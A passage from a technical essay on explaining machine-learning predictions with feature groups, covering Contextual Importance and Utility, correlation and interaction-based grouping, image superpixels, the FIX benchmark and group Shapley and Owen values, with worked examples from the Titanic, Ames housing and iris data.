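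|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Age | 0.708 | 0.870 | very important, very good |
| | Family | 0.550 | 0.593 | important, average |
| | Wealth | 0.390 | 0.610 | slightly important, good |
| | Sex | 0.278 | 0 | slightly important, very bad |
| | Port | 0.076 | 1 | not important, very good |
| Inside "family" | Siblings or spouses: 0 | 0.593 | 1 | important, very good |
| | Parents or children: 0 | 0.407 | 0 | important, very bad |

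A reader who looks only at the concepts learns that Johnny's family situation is "average", but misses that having no siblings aboard is the best value for him and having no parents aboard is the worst.

With more than two levels, the relative importances multiply. If a concept has a CI of 0.5, a smaller concept inside it has a relative CI of 0.6, and a feature inside that one has a relative CI of 0.5, the feature's ordinary CI is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The R package would label each of the three values "important", but the feature's ordinary CI is "not important" on the same scale.

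The descent also depends on using the right range for the concept. If the user does not supply the concept's scores, the code in *R/TextualCIU.R* estimates the range from the features the user asked about, even if they are only some of the concept's members. Asking about siblings alone would then give them a relative CI of about 1 instead of 0.593. Supplying the concept's scores, as the guide does, avoids this.

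### The Ames houses

The largest published example uses 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Främling trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the sale price from 80 features. A bar chart with 80 bars is unreadable, so he used a vocabulary of nine concepts based on common-sense knowledge about houses. The next table lists them in order of importance for house 433, whose predicted price is $477,919. The feature counts come from the R guide, and the examples come from the column order in the data.

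| Concept | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| House condition | 6 | overall quality, year built |
| Basement | 10 | quality, finished area |
| Above-ground living area | 1 | |
| Garage | 6 | number of cars, condition |
| First-floor surface | 1 | |
| House aesthetics | 5 | roof material, exterior covering |
| Lot | 7 | area, shape, slope |
| Access | 2 | nearby roads and railways |
| House type | 4 | type of dwelling, roof style |

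"House condition" comes first, so a short explanation would be that the house is expensive mainly because of its condition. The second chart breaks this concept down into its features. In order of importance, they are the year of construction (2007), the overall quality ("very excellent"), the exterior quality ("excellent"), the overall condition ("average"), the year of remodelling (2007) and the exterior condition ("typical").

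The two features that rate the condition of the house are fourth and last, and their values are unremarkable. The house is expensive because it is new and well built, so "Age and quality" would be a better name for the group. A reader who saw only the current name, and not the features in the group, would misunderstand why the house is expensive.

Främling then asks why house 433 is more expensive than house 1638, whose predicted price is $439,581. The contrastive chart uses the same nine concepts. "House condition" accounts for the largest difference, followed by the basement and the above-ground living area. The chart's scale ends just above 0.05. With a reference range of $700,000, 0.05 corresponds to $35,000, nearly as much as the $38,338 between the two predictions, although Främling describes the differences as small. The reader can again open a concept to look for the features behind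 the difference.

The nine concepts contain only 42 of the 80 features. None of them includes column 12, which is the neighbourhood according to the column list on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. Bedrooms, fireplaces and pools are missing as well. A reader cannot tell from the chart whether the neighbourhood matters more than anything shown. A tenth concept called "everything else" would show how much the chart leaves out, although finding the extremes for 38 features at once would be hard.

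The concept "Access" contains two columns that describe what is near the house. The columns for road access type and alley access type are not in any group.

Some quantities are also split across concepts. The above-ground living area includes the first floor, but the two are separate concepts, so the software can enlarge the first floor without changing the total. It may then test a house whose first floor is larger than its entire above-ground living area.

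### A demonstration without a comparison

Främling's papers show that one can explain the price of a house with nine concepts, but they do not test whether these nine are better than others. *Explainable Machine Learning through Contextual Importance and Utility*, the overview page of the Python package py-ciu, describes intermediate concepts as necessary for "correct" explanations when features depend on each other, but it reports no measurements to support this. In his 2024 paper, Främling attributes the lack of comparisons to other methods not having these capabilities, but he could still have compared two vocabularies within his own method.

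A high score for a concept is not evidence that the vocabulary is well chosen, because the subset rule also applies to groups chosen at random. Large groups also have an advantage over small ones. "Basement" has ten features and ranks second, while "Access" has two and ranks eighth. Size is not the only factor, since living area ranks third with a single feature, but a fair test would compare "Basement" with random groups of ten features. Another test is which vocabulary best helps people predict how changes to a house affect the model's output.

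Other sensible groupings exist. The textbook chapter *The Ames Housing Data* describes the columns under headings that include house characteristics, location, lot information, and ratings of condition and quality. A concept based on the last heading could combine the ratings of the house, basement and garage, which Främling puts in three different concepts. It would leave out the year of construction, the most important feature of his "House condition". "Condition" could therefore have a different score in each vocabulary, even for the same house and model.

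### Names that nobody checks

The software never compares a concept's name with its features. An analyst could rename "Basement" to "Garden", and every score would stay the same.

Främling's Python version of the Ames vocabulary shows that the program can run without reporting an error even when a group contains the wrong features. The column numbers in "House condition" are all one higher than in the R version, while those in "Access", "Lot" and "House type" are unchanged. Unless the columns are also in a different order, these groups cannot all contain the same features as before. If the unchanged numbers are correct, "House condition" has lost the overall quality and gained the roof style. If the higher numbers are correct, "Access" now contains the neighbourhood.

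The simplest protection is to print the members' names next to each concept, not just their column numbers. The Python version similarly defines "Basement" as every column with "Bsmt" in its name. This avoids counting errors, but it still depends on how the columns were named.

### Overlapping groups

In the Python vocabulary, column 21 belongs to both "House type" and "House condition". This overlap was probably a mistake, but groups can overlap because CI and CU are defined for any set of features. Overlap can also be useful when a feature fits more than one concept, as overall quality could reasonably belong to both "condition" and "prestige".

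Overlapping groups make the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model's predicted price for a house depends only on overall quality, a feature that belongs to two concepts. Both concepts then have a CI of 1, and a reader could think the predicted price has two separate explanations. A contrast between two houses would also count the same difference in quality twice. If groups overlap, the explanation should identify the shared features.

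Nesting is overlap in which one group contains all of another. According to the py-ciu documentation, the features being explained should normally be a subset of the target concept, although the mathematics does not require it. When they are not a subset, relative importance is hard to interpret. If a garage could change the price by $60,000 and a basement by $40,000, the garage would have an importance of 1.5 relative to the basement, which compares the two concepts but does not describe a part of the basement's effect.

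### Categories stored in several columns

Some features have to be grouped before any explanation makes sense. Many models accept only numbers, so programmers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with a column of zeros and ones for each possible value. A first-class passenger has a 1 in the "first class" column and a 0 in all the others. If the software changes only that column, the passenger has no class, and if it changes only the "second class" column, the passenger has two.

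Grouping the columns is not enough, because the software must also keep exactly one of them at 1. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to its output for first class, 0.2 for second and 0.1 for third. For a first-class passenger, the scores depend on how the columns vary:

| What varies | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-class column only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
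| All three columns, freely | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All three columns, with exactly one at 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

Only the last row describes the passenger's class. Varying the class columns independently triples the importance of class and makes first class look average, because the search then includes a passenger who is in all three classes.

The default search in Python would produce the middle row, since it tries every combination of lowest and highest values. The seven classes in the Titanic data give 128 combinations, of which only 7 are possible. py-ciu strongly recommends declaring which features are categorical, but this solves the problem only if each categorical feature is stored in a single column. Declaring seven separate columns as categorical, each with the values 0 and 1, would still allow all 128 combinations. The user can replace the search with one that tries only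 valid combinations, or write a small function that takes the class itself and creates the columns before calling the model. The R package reads the possible values directly if the data store the class as a categorical column.

### Turning scores into words

Since CI and CU have fixed ranges, a program can translate them into words using only a list of limits, without knowing the scores of other features. Främling sees this as an advantage over Shapley values and LIME, whose values have no fixed maximum.

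The R package divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands. The CI labels are "not important", "slightly important", "important", "very important" and "extremely important", and the CU labels run from "very bad" to "very good". Anjomshoae and colleagues used four equal bands in 2019, with "rather important" above "important". *Decision Explanation* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2020) kept the four bands to explain how a neural network recognises emotional states from body sensors, but replaced the label "typical" with "favorable". The R source file also shows how to set different limits, with an example in which any value above 0.3 is at least "very important".

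The same score can therefore get very different words:

| Score | Four bands (2019) | R package, default | R package, custom example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin class, Johnny D: 0.198 | not important | not important | important |
| Sepal size and shape, virginica: 0.399 | important | slightly important | very important |
| Petal size and shape, virginica: 0.903 | highly important | extremely important | extremely important |

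None of these works justifies its limits with evidence of how people understand the words. What counts as important also depends on the decision. A group that can change the risk of death by 0.1 matters to a patient, but it would fall under "not important" on the default scale.

The words also change when the reader opens a concept, because the program then applies the same limits to relative scores. For the same boy and the same model, Johnny's cabin class is "not important" in the list of single features (CI 0.198) but "important" in the explanation of "wealth" (relative CI 0.508). Adding "for his survival" or "for his wealth" to each sentence would prevent this confusion.

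Anjomshoae and colleagues argue that explanations do not need exact CU values and that, for CI, the order of the features matters more than precision. Describing the values in words usually hides small errors, but it magnifies errors near the limit between two descriptions. If a slightly better search raised the CI of cabin class from 0.198 to 0.201, the description would change from "not important" to "slightly important".

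Groups with no effect need their own wording. In one of the two cases Fouladgar and colleagues explained, five of the seven sensor signals have a CI of 0, and the table shows their undefined CU as 0 too. The lowest of the four bands starts just above 0, so no word covers these scores. On the R package's scale, a printed CU of 0 becomes "very bad". A program should leave out the second half of the sentence when CI is 0.

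### The iris with swapped labels

The 2019 paper by Anjomshoae and colleagues contains an explanation with wrong names. It explains why a neural network classified a flower as a virginica, and gives the petals as 7 cm long and 3.2 cm wide and the sepals as 6 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. Främling's 2020 paper gives the same four numbers with the petals and sepals swapped.

Fisher's data support the 2020 version. No petal in the data is longer than 6.9 cm or wider than 2.5 cm, and no sepal is narrower than 2.0 cm, so three of the four values in the 2019 paper are outside the range for their label. If the sepal and petal labels are swapped, all four are within range. One of Fisher's virginicas has almost the same measurements, with sepals of 7.2 by 3.2 cm and petals of 6.0 by 1.8 cm. The numbers are also in the data set's usual order, which starts with the sepals. The network therefore probably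 received the correct measurements, and only the labels in the paper were wrong.

The next table gives the 2019 scores under both sets of names.

| Name in 2019 | Probable correct name | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | Petal length | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sepal width | Petal width | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Petal length | Sepal length | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Petal width | Sepal width | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that sepal length is the most important feature and petal width the least. With the names corrected, petal length is the most important and sepal width the least, as in the 2020 network. The corrected ranking also fits the data much better. *Iris Plants Database*, the description that accompanies the data, gives correlations with the species of 0.95 for petal length and 0.96 for petal width, but 0.78 for sepal length and −0.42 for sepal width.

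With intermediate concepts, the explanation would have given "sepal size and shape" as the main reason and sounded just as plausible to anyone who does not know irises. A program could have caught this particular error by checking whether each value was within the range of the column with the same name.

Even with the names corrected, the explanation still contains errors. All four CUs should use the same current output for virginica, but the 2019 table uses four different values (0.92, 0.39, 1 and 0.91). An output of 0.92 or more would also lie outside the range of 0.01 to 0.56 reported for the feature in the last row. The scores are therefore unreliable, although the order of the features agrees with later results.

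The verbal scale would not have shown most of the features' order anyway, because three of the four have a CI and a CU above 0.75 and are therefore all "highly important" and "very typical".

### What "size and shape" means

Even with the right labels, the name "petal size and shape" is too broad for a group that contains only petal length and width. These two features do not describe the petal's outline, and they do not separate size from shape, because increasing the length alone makes a petal both larger and narrower in proportion.

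To separate the two, we can calculate new variables from the old ones. A natural choice is

size = √(length × width),
shape = length / width.

For the flower in Främling's 2020 paper, this gives:

| Part | Length | Width | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal | 6 cm | 1.8 cm | 3.29 cm | 3.33 |
| Sepal | 7 cm | 3.2 cm | 4.73 cm | 2.19 |

The sepals are larger, and the petals are more elongated. No information is lost, because length = size × √shape and width = size / √shape. A function can convert size and shape back into length and width before calling the classifier, so the analyst can explain the classifier in terms of the new variables without retraining it.

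We vary the petal's size without changing its shape by multiplying its length and width by the same number. Within the ranges in Fisher's data, the petal can shrink to 1 by 0.3 cm or grow to 6.9 by 2.07 cm. As it shrinks, its measurements come very close to those of real petals, such as a versicolor's (4.7 by 1.4 cm) and a setosa's (1.7 by 0.5 cm). Varying size this way produces more realistic petals than varying length or width alone.

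To vary the shape with the size fixed, we change the petal's length and width while keeping length × width at 10.8. The allowed petals then range from 4.32 by 2.5 cm to 6.9 by 1.57 cm, and their shape ranges from 1.73 to 4.41.

These limits apply only to petals of this size. Across all allowed lengths and widths, the shape can range from 0.4 to 69. If the software used that whole range for this flower, it would test a petal 27 cm long and 0.4 cm wide. The conversion function therefore has to reject combinations whose length or width is out of range.

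The importance of each variable depends on what stays fixed. Suppose a classifier's output is length × width / 17.25, so that it depends only on the petal's approximate area and reaches 1 for the largest allowed petal. The test flower then has these scores:

| What varies | What stays fixed | CI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Width | 0.62 |
| Width | Length | 0.83 |
| Size | Shape | 0.81 |
| Shape | Size, as √(length × width) | 0 |
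| Shape | Size, as length alone | 0.83 |

The last two rows use the same definition of shape, but its importance changes from 0 to 0.83. If size is the length, changing the shape changes the width and therefore the area. If size is the square root of the product, changing the shape does not change the area.

Both measures of size are legitimate. In 1970 the biostatistician James Mosimann defined a size variable as any measure that grows in proportion when an organism is enlarged without changing its form, and shape as the ratios that stay the same. Length, width and the square root of their product all qualify as size variables. He showed that, apart from trivial cases, shape can be statistically independent of at most one size variable. An explanation in which shape does not matter therefore has to specify which measure of size it uses.

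Length and width together, however, describe the same petals as size and shape, so the CI and CU of the whole group are the same for either pair, provided the allowed petals are the same. Only the division into members depends on the choice of variables, so "petal size and shape" is a fair name for the group as a whole.

Främling's published scores give the petals a CI of 0.903 for virginica, but they can't be used to work out how much of this comes from size and how much from shape. Apart from sampling error, neither can have a CI above 0.903. Size seems to matter more, because every flower in Fisher's data with petals at least as large as the test flower's is a virginica, although the shape of these petals ranges from about 2.1 to 3.5. Testing this on the network would require two short series of model runs, one for size and one for shape.

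The ratio of petal size to sepal size is also part of a flower's shape, but neither concept includes it. This ratio is 0.69 for the test flower and 0.13 for the first setosa in the data. To explain it, an analyst has to vary all four features together or calculate the ratio as a new variable.

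## Finding groups from data and from image regions

When nobody has defined the concepts in advance, a program can group features by their correlations in the data or their interactions in the model, or it can learn the groups together with the predictor. Images need such a method because nobody can sort thousands of pixels into concepts by hand. None of these methods produces names for the groups, so a person still has to decide what each one represents.

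### Clustering correlated features

Pękala, Woźnica and Biecek (2021), in *Triplot*, describe an R package that groups numerical features in four steps:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of features. The default is Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the values.
2. Put each feature in a group of its own, then join the two most strongly correlated features.
3. Keep joining the two most similar groups. The similarity of two groups is the weakest correlation between a member of one and a member of the other.
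4. Cut the resulting tree at a chosen level. With a level of 0.8, every two features in a group have a correlation of at least 0.8, ignoring the sign.

On the Iris data, this procedure does not recover Främling's two concepts. The rank correlation is 0.94 between petal length and petal width, 0.88 between petal length and sepal length, and 0.83 between petal width and sepal length, but only −0.17 between the two sepal measurements. The petal features join first, then sepal length, and finally sepal width, so no cut-off level produces the concept "sepal size and shape".

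Pękala and colleagues' own example has a similar mismatch. They trained a random forest to predict the market value of about 5,000 football players from 37 features. In these data, short passing correlates strongly with the goalkeeping skills, presumably because goalkeepers score low on passing and everyone else scores low on goalkeeping. The hand-made categories, however, put short passing under "attacking".

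To score groups for one player, the package draws other players at random and replaces the values in one or two of their groups with this player's values. It then fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction. For the most valuable player, the hand-made groups "movement", "skill", "mentality" and "attacking" raised the prediction most. The scores are unstable when the sample is small, and they are close to zero for an average player.

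A correlation tree is the same for every model trained on the data. It cannot show that a bank's model requires both a sufficient income and a clean credit record if the two are uncorrelated among applicants. A program has to run the model to find such a group of features.

### Merging features that interact

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, build groups from a network's calculations. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, splits the values in each layer into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from the rest of the input. The group's part of the final output is its score. The search then works as follows:

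1. Score every word or pixel alone, and select those with the highest scores.
2. Extend each selected group by one adjacent word or pixel.
3. Rank the extended groups by how much the addition raised the score, and select the best.
4. Repeat until the groups cover the whole sentence, or for a set number of rounds for a picture.

For the phrase "not very good", the method first groups "very good", which is very positive, and then "not very good", which is negative. In a photograph of an ice hockey player, it merges the puck with the player's skates. Only the merged patch distinguishes "puck" from the other likely classes, so the network relies on the skates as well as the puck.

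Because these groups grow by adding neighbours, they cannot join two distant words directly. Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) presented in *How does this interaction affect me?*, has no such restriction. It compares the instance with a neutral baseline, such as a blank sentence or a black image, and tests each pair of features i and j with four runs of the model:

interaction = f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither).

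Here "only i" means that i has the instance's value and j has the baseline's. The result is zero if the two effects are additive. For logical OR with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The test also needs values for the remaining features, so Archipelago runs it once with the instance's values and once with the baseline's, then averages the squared results. The second setting can reveal interactions that the first misses. For example, the earlier function outputs 1 only when all ten inputs are 1. At the instance where all ten are 0, no pair has any effect while the other eight inputs stay at 0. When those eight are set to a baseline of 1, the test gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for every pair. Archipelago would still miss an interaction that requires five inputs at the instance's values and five at the baseline's. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures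 are unlikely.

Archipelago then merges pairs that share a feature, so if a interacts with b and b with c, all three form one group. A group's score is the model's output when only that group's features have the instance's values, minus the output for the baseline. This score differs from the strength of the interaction. In a negative film review, the interaction of "bad" and "awful" is positive because the two words together are less negative than the sum of their separate effects, but their score as a group is negative, as a reader would expect.

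Merging every interacting pair can make groups too large. In Främling's iris network, the sepals and petals interact strongly for setosa, so this would probably put all four features in one group. Tsang and colleagues merge only the three strongest pairs for sentences and the five strongest for X-rays. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a newer method for image classifiers, compares it with Archipelago and limits both methods to five sets. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) chooses the partition that best balances accuracy against complexity, and uses a statistical test to discard weak candidates. An exhaustive search is rarely practical, since even ten features can be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

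The groups also depend on the scale of the output. Tsang and colleagues use the score that a classifier calculates before converting it to a probability. On that scale, logistic regression has no interactions, so Archipelago would leave all the model's features separate, even if they interact strongly in the probability.

### Learning groups together with the predictor

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, turn an existing model into one that bases its predictions on groups. The new model has three parts:

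- A *group generator* selects up to 20 groups for each instance, each with 20% of the features.
- The original model, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with all other features masked.
- A *group selector* gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final prediction is the weighted sum.

Training adjusts the generator and selector using only the correct answers, without any examples of good groups.

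The product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), where removing a feature sets it to 0, illustrates the argument for groups. Adding either feature alone to an empty input changes nothing, so each should contribute 0. Adding both raises the output by 1, so their contributions should sum to 1. No two numbers satisfy these conditions, but a single group of both features with a contribution of 1 does. You and colleagues prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. They attribute the difficulty to correlated features, but their proof concerns products, which are interactions in the model.

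The explanation matches the new model exactly, but the new model is less accurate than the original:

| Task | Original model | Sum-of-Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (error) | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| Answering questions about a text (error) | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Estimating two properties of the universe from maps of matter (mean squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 |

No other group-based model in their comparison had a lower error on any task. But someone who wants to know why the original classifier made a decision gets an explanation of a different model.

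In the cosmology task, many of the learned groups could be named because they matched structures that cosmologists already recognise: large empty regions (voids) and dense spots (clusters). On average, voids contributed 50.7% to the estimate of the universe's matter density when the model used them, and clusters contributed 34.0%.

### Cutting a picture into regions

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 raw features. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) points out that a single pixel doesn't show where it came from or what it means. Changing one pixel also rarely affects the classifier's output. Explanations of image classifiers therefore use regions, often called superpixels.

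The simplest regions are the squares of a grid. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a common alternative, SLIC, which represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. The algorithm spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. This produces compact regions of similar colour. Other methods include Quickshift, which looks for dense clusters of similar pixels, and watershed, which treats the picture as a landscape and floods it from its lowest points (*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) lists several).

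None of these algorithms recognises objects, so a grey cat on a grey sofa can share a region with the sofa, and a striped cat can be split into many regions.

### Scoring an image region

The image version of Contextual Importance and Utility, which Främling, Knapič and Malhi (2021) introduced in *ciu.image*, tests each region only as visible or hidden, although in principle a region's importance depends on everything that could appear there. The R package divides the picture into about 50 regions with SLIC and hides a region by replacing it with a plain background. With 50 regions, it runs the model 51 times, once on the original picture and once for each region.

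With only two outputs, CI is the size of the change when the region is hidden. CU is 1 if hiding the region lowers the output and 0 if it raises it. If hiding a cat's ear lowers the probability of "Egyptian cat" from 0.49 to 0.30, the ear has a CI of 0.19 and a CU of 1. Its contextual influence is 0.19 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.095, half the change. CU no longer shows how much better the region could be, which was its main use for the iris petals. CI can also be too low, as in any search that misses the extremes.

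Hiding one region at a time fails when several regions show the same evidence. Främling and colleagues encountered this OR problem with pictures from a capsule that films the digestive tract. The classifier labels a picture "bleeding" if any part shows blood, so hiding one of several bleeding spots changes little. Their "inverse" option identifies each bleeding spot separately by hiding everything except one region, but it can miss regions that are informative only in combination.

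The regions could also form larger concepts, such as a cat's head. Scoring such a concept in full would require trying every combination of visible and hidden regions, so the computation would grow as fast as it does for numerical features.

Främling and colleagues compared the package with LIME on two well-known photographs and on the capsule pictures. For the capsule pictures, they trained a network on 2,941 images, and it correctly classified 98.58% of another 354.

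| Picture | Image CIU | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30 seconds | 5 min 44 s |
| Dog playing a guitar | 18 seconds | 4 min 44 s |
| Capsule picture | under 7 seconds | about 1 min 40 s |

CIU was therefore about 11 to 16 times faster, although the paper concludes that it was "orders of magnitude" faster. Unlike LIME, it gives the same result every time. For the cat, CIU highlighted different regions for "Egyptian cat", "tabby" and "tiger cat", whereas LIME highlighted largely the same regions for all three. With its default settings, LIME gave no explanation for the pictures without bleeding or for many of those with bleeding. A panel of users judged CIU's bleeding regions correct. These regions also corresponded to the outlines supplied with the data, but the paper does not measure how closely.

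### Regions, smoothing or method?

CIU and LIME can differ in both how they select samples and how they calculate scores, so comparing them directly does not show which difference matters. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated these choices in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They tested over 300 combinations of regions (a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 SLIC regions), samples and score calculations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three neural networks, which took nearly a billion runs. The five score calculations were CIU, LIME, SHAP, PDA, which uses the average fall in the output when a region is hidden, and RISE, which uses the average output when it is visible.

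They also softened the edges of hidden regions with a Gaussian filter, so that pixels fade into the background colour. Each pixel can then have its own score, a weighted average of the scores of nearby regions, instead of sharing one score with every other pixel in its region.

To judge an explanation, they hid the picture's pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least influential pixels and once with the most influential. A good explanation keeps the predicted class's probability high in the first case and makes it fall quickly in the second. The measure is the difference between the two average probabilities, in percentage points:

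| Regions | Scores for | CIU | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | whole regions | 11.6 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | pixels | 14.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | whole regions | 15.7 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | pixels | 16.8 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Leaving CIU aside, switching from a grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points for whole regions, while the methods within each row differ by at most 1.3. This supports the paper's title. The case for smoothing is weaker, because pixel scores add 1.6 to 2.1 points on a grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 with SLIC. Part of that gain may arise because the test hides pixels with equal scores in an arbitrary order.

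Sampling matters more than any of these choices. When the software hides one region at a time, all five methods average 13.3. With 400 random combinations of hidden regions, the four methods tested average between 22.3 and 24.1, and with several thousand they reach 24.0 to 25.8.

Pihlgren and Främling tested CIU only with one region hidden or one region visible, so its low scores in the table are not evidence that its formula is worse. With those samples, CIU, PDA and RISE rank the regions identically, and LIME and SHAP converge on the same ranking. For ranking regions, the simple image version of CIU is thus equivalent to measuring how the output changes when each region is hidden. Pihlgren and Främling left groups of regions out of the study because their test needs a score for each region. They caution that nobody knows whether explanations with higher scores are more useful to people.

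### When regions hide what the model uses

SLIC works well for photographs but can be a poor choice for other images. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain how a network classifies scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They compared SLIC regions with boxes around each piece of text, found with text-recognition software. Explanations from repeated runs were much more consistent with text boxes than with SLIC (average rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.79). Adding the most important regions back to a blank page also restored the network's prediction faster when those regions were text boxes.

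Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their category, and networks learn to rely on it. In a sample of 60 documents, the code was the top-ranked region in 15 when text boxes were used as regions. In ten of those 15, it was not among the top five SLIC regions, and its average rank was about 39. The code is small, so SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding paper. An analyst who saw only the SLIC explanation would probably miss that the network was using the code.

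Some of the stability comes from having fewer regions to score. A plain 4 × 4 grid was even more consistent than the text boxes, at 0.98, and adding a fine grid around the text boxes reduced their consistency to 0.62.

### Do found groups match experts' concepts?

In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) measured how well automatically found groups match the concepts of surgeons, radiologists, cosmologists and psychologists. For two of the six data sets, they had outlines of the relevant body parts. A group's score is its best overlap with any outlined part, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the final score is the average over all pixels.

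| Grouping | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Random pixels | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Segment Anything, a large segmentation model | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Quickshift regions clustered by similarity | 0.284 | 0.263 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 |

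For surgery, putting the whole image in one group scores higher than every method of finding groups, because that group's score equals the share of the image covered by the largest outlined part, about 46% on average. Such a group explains nothing, so the score partly reflects the size of the regions. The X-ray outlines are also less reliable because they came from another trained model, not from radiologists.

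Grouping did not help with text either. Single words matched psychologists' categories for politeness slightly better than Archipelago's groups did (0.685 against 0.677), and the gap was larger for emotion (0.118 against 0.053). But grouping helped with the changing brightness of stars, where clustering scored 0.262 and simple slices of time scored at most 0.056.

A successor, *T-FIX* by Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to language models' written explanations. It compares the claims in these explanations with criteria that experts approved for seven tasks. Among the six models tested, high accuracy did not guarantee explanations that matched the experts' reasoning. T-FIX assesses claims rather than groups of features, so it does not update the results in the table.

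FIX does not test whether a model uses the groups. A low score can mean that the grouping method failed, or that the model combines things that experts keep apart. For example, a group containing the hockey network's puck and skates would score badly against outlines of separate objects, but splitting the group would hide how the network recognises a puck. Conversely, a surgeon can easily read an explanation in terms of organs, even if the model relies on a boundary between two of them.

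Contextual Importance and Utility can score both kinds of group, so an analyst can use both. For the hockey picture, the analyst could hide the puck, then the skates, then both. If hiding either one removes most of the "puck" score, and hiding both removes little more, the analyst can keep the two familiar names in the explanation and add that the network gives a high "puck" score only when both are visible.

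## Dividing a prediction among groups with Shapley values

If hiding the puck and hiding the skates each removes most of the "puck" score, the two effects add up to more than the whole score. Shapley values avoid this by dividing one fixed amount among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 for games in which several players earn a payoff together and must split it. In an explanation, the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's outputs for the instance and for a baseline.

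### A game with three features

A three-way AND outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1. Its output is 1 for the instance (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0, 0), so the gap to divide is 1. We start at the baseline and switch the features to the instance's values one at a time, crediting each feature with the change it causes. The output stays at 0 until the last switch, so the last feature gets all the credit. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

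The general formula for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S have the instance's values. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For feature 1 of the AND function, only S = {2, 3} makes a difference, and its weight is 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3.

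*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains that the Shapley rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the values add up to the gap, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets 0, and a feature's value for the sum of two models is the sum of its values for each model.

A trained model rarely has a natural "off" setting like 0, so software usually fills in the missing features with values from other instances in the data and averages the outputs. This makes the average prediction the baseline.

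### Three scores for one group

Suppose an analyst groups features 1 and 2 and leaves feature 3 alone. There are three common ways to score the group:

- Add the members' Shapley values. The group gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.
- Treat the group as one player. Two players remain, and each is equally likely to come last, so the group gets 1/2.
- Divide the gap between the groups, then divide each group's share among its members. The group again gets 1/2, and features 1 and 2 get 1/4 each.

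Feature 3 gets 1/3 if the analyst adds up single values, and 1/2 otherwise.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend treating each group of features as one player. The formula stays the same, with groups in place of features, but there are far fewer combinations to calculate. Putting 50 features into 5 groups reduces the number by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. They used the method to explain a random forest that predicts whether a customer will make a car insurance claim, sorting its 23 features into three groups, "personal information", "track record" and "car information". For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, the personal information lowered the predicted risk, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car information raised it.

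The method also works for categories stored in several columns. For example, if the software always replaces a Titanic passenger's cabin-class columns as a group, using the values of another real passenger, every altered passenger has exactly one cabin class.

Dividing the gap in two stages gives the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group are next to each other. For the AND function, these are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 comes last in two of the four, and features 1 and 2 come last in one each. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, describes the two stages as an outer game in which whole groups join at once and an inner game in which players join one at a time. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) relies on the fact that the members' Owen values add up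 to the group's Shapley value. A reader can therefore divide a concept's score among its members without changing that score or any other concept's.

### Why the scores disagree

The methods disagree because they divide interactions differently. We can write any game as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defines a set's term as its payoff minus the terms of all its smaller subsets. In the three-way AND, only the set of all three features has a nonzero term, which is 1.

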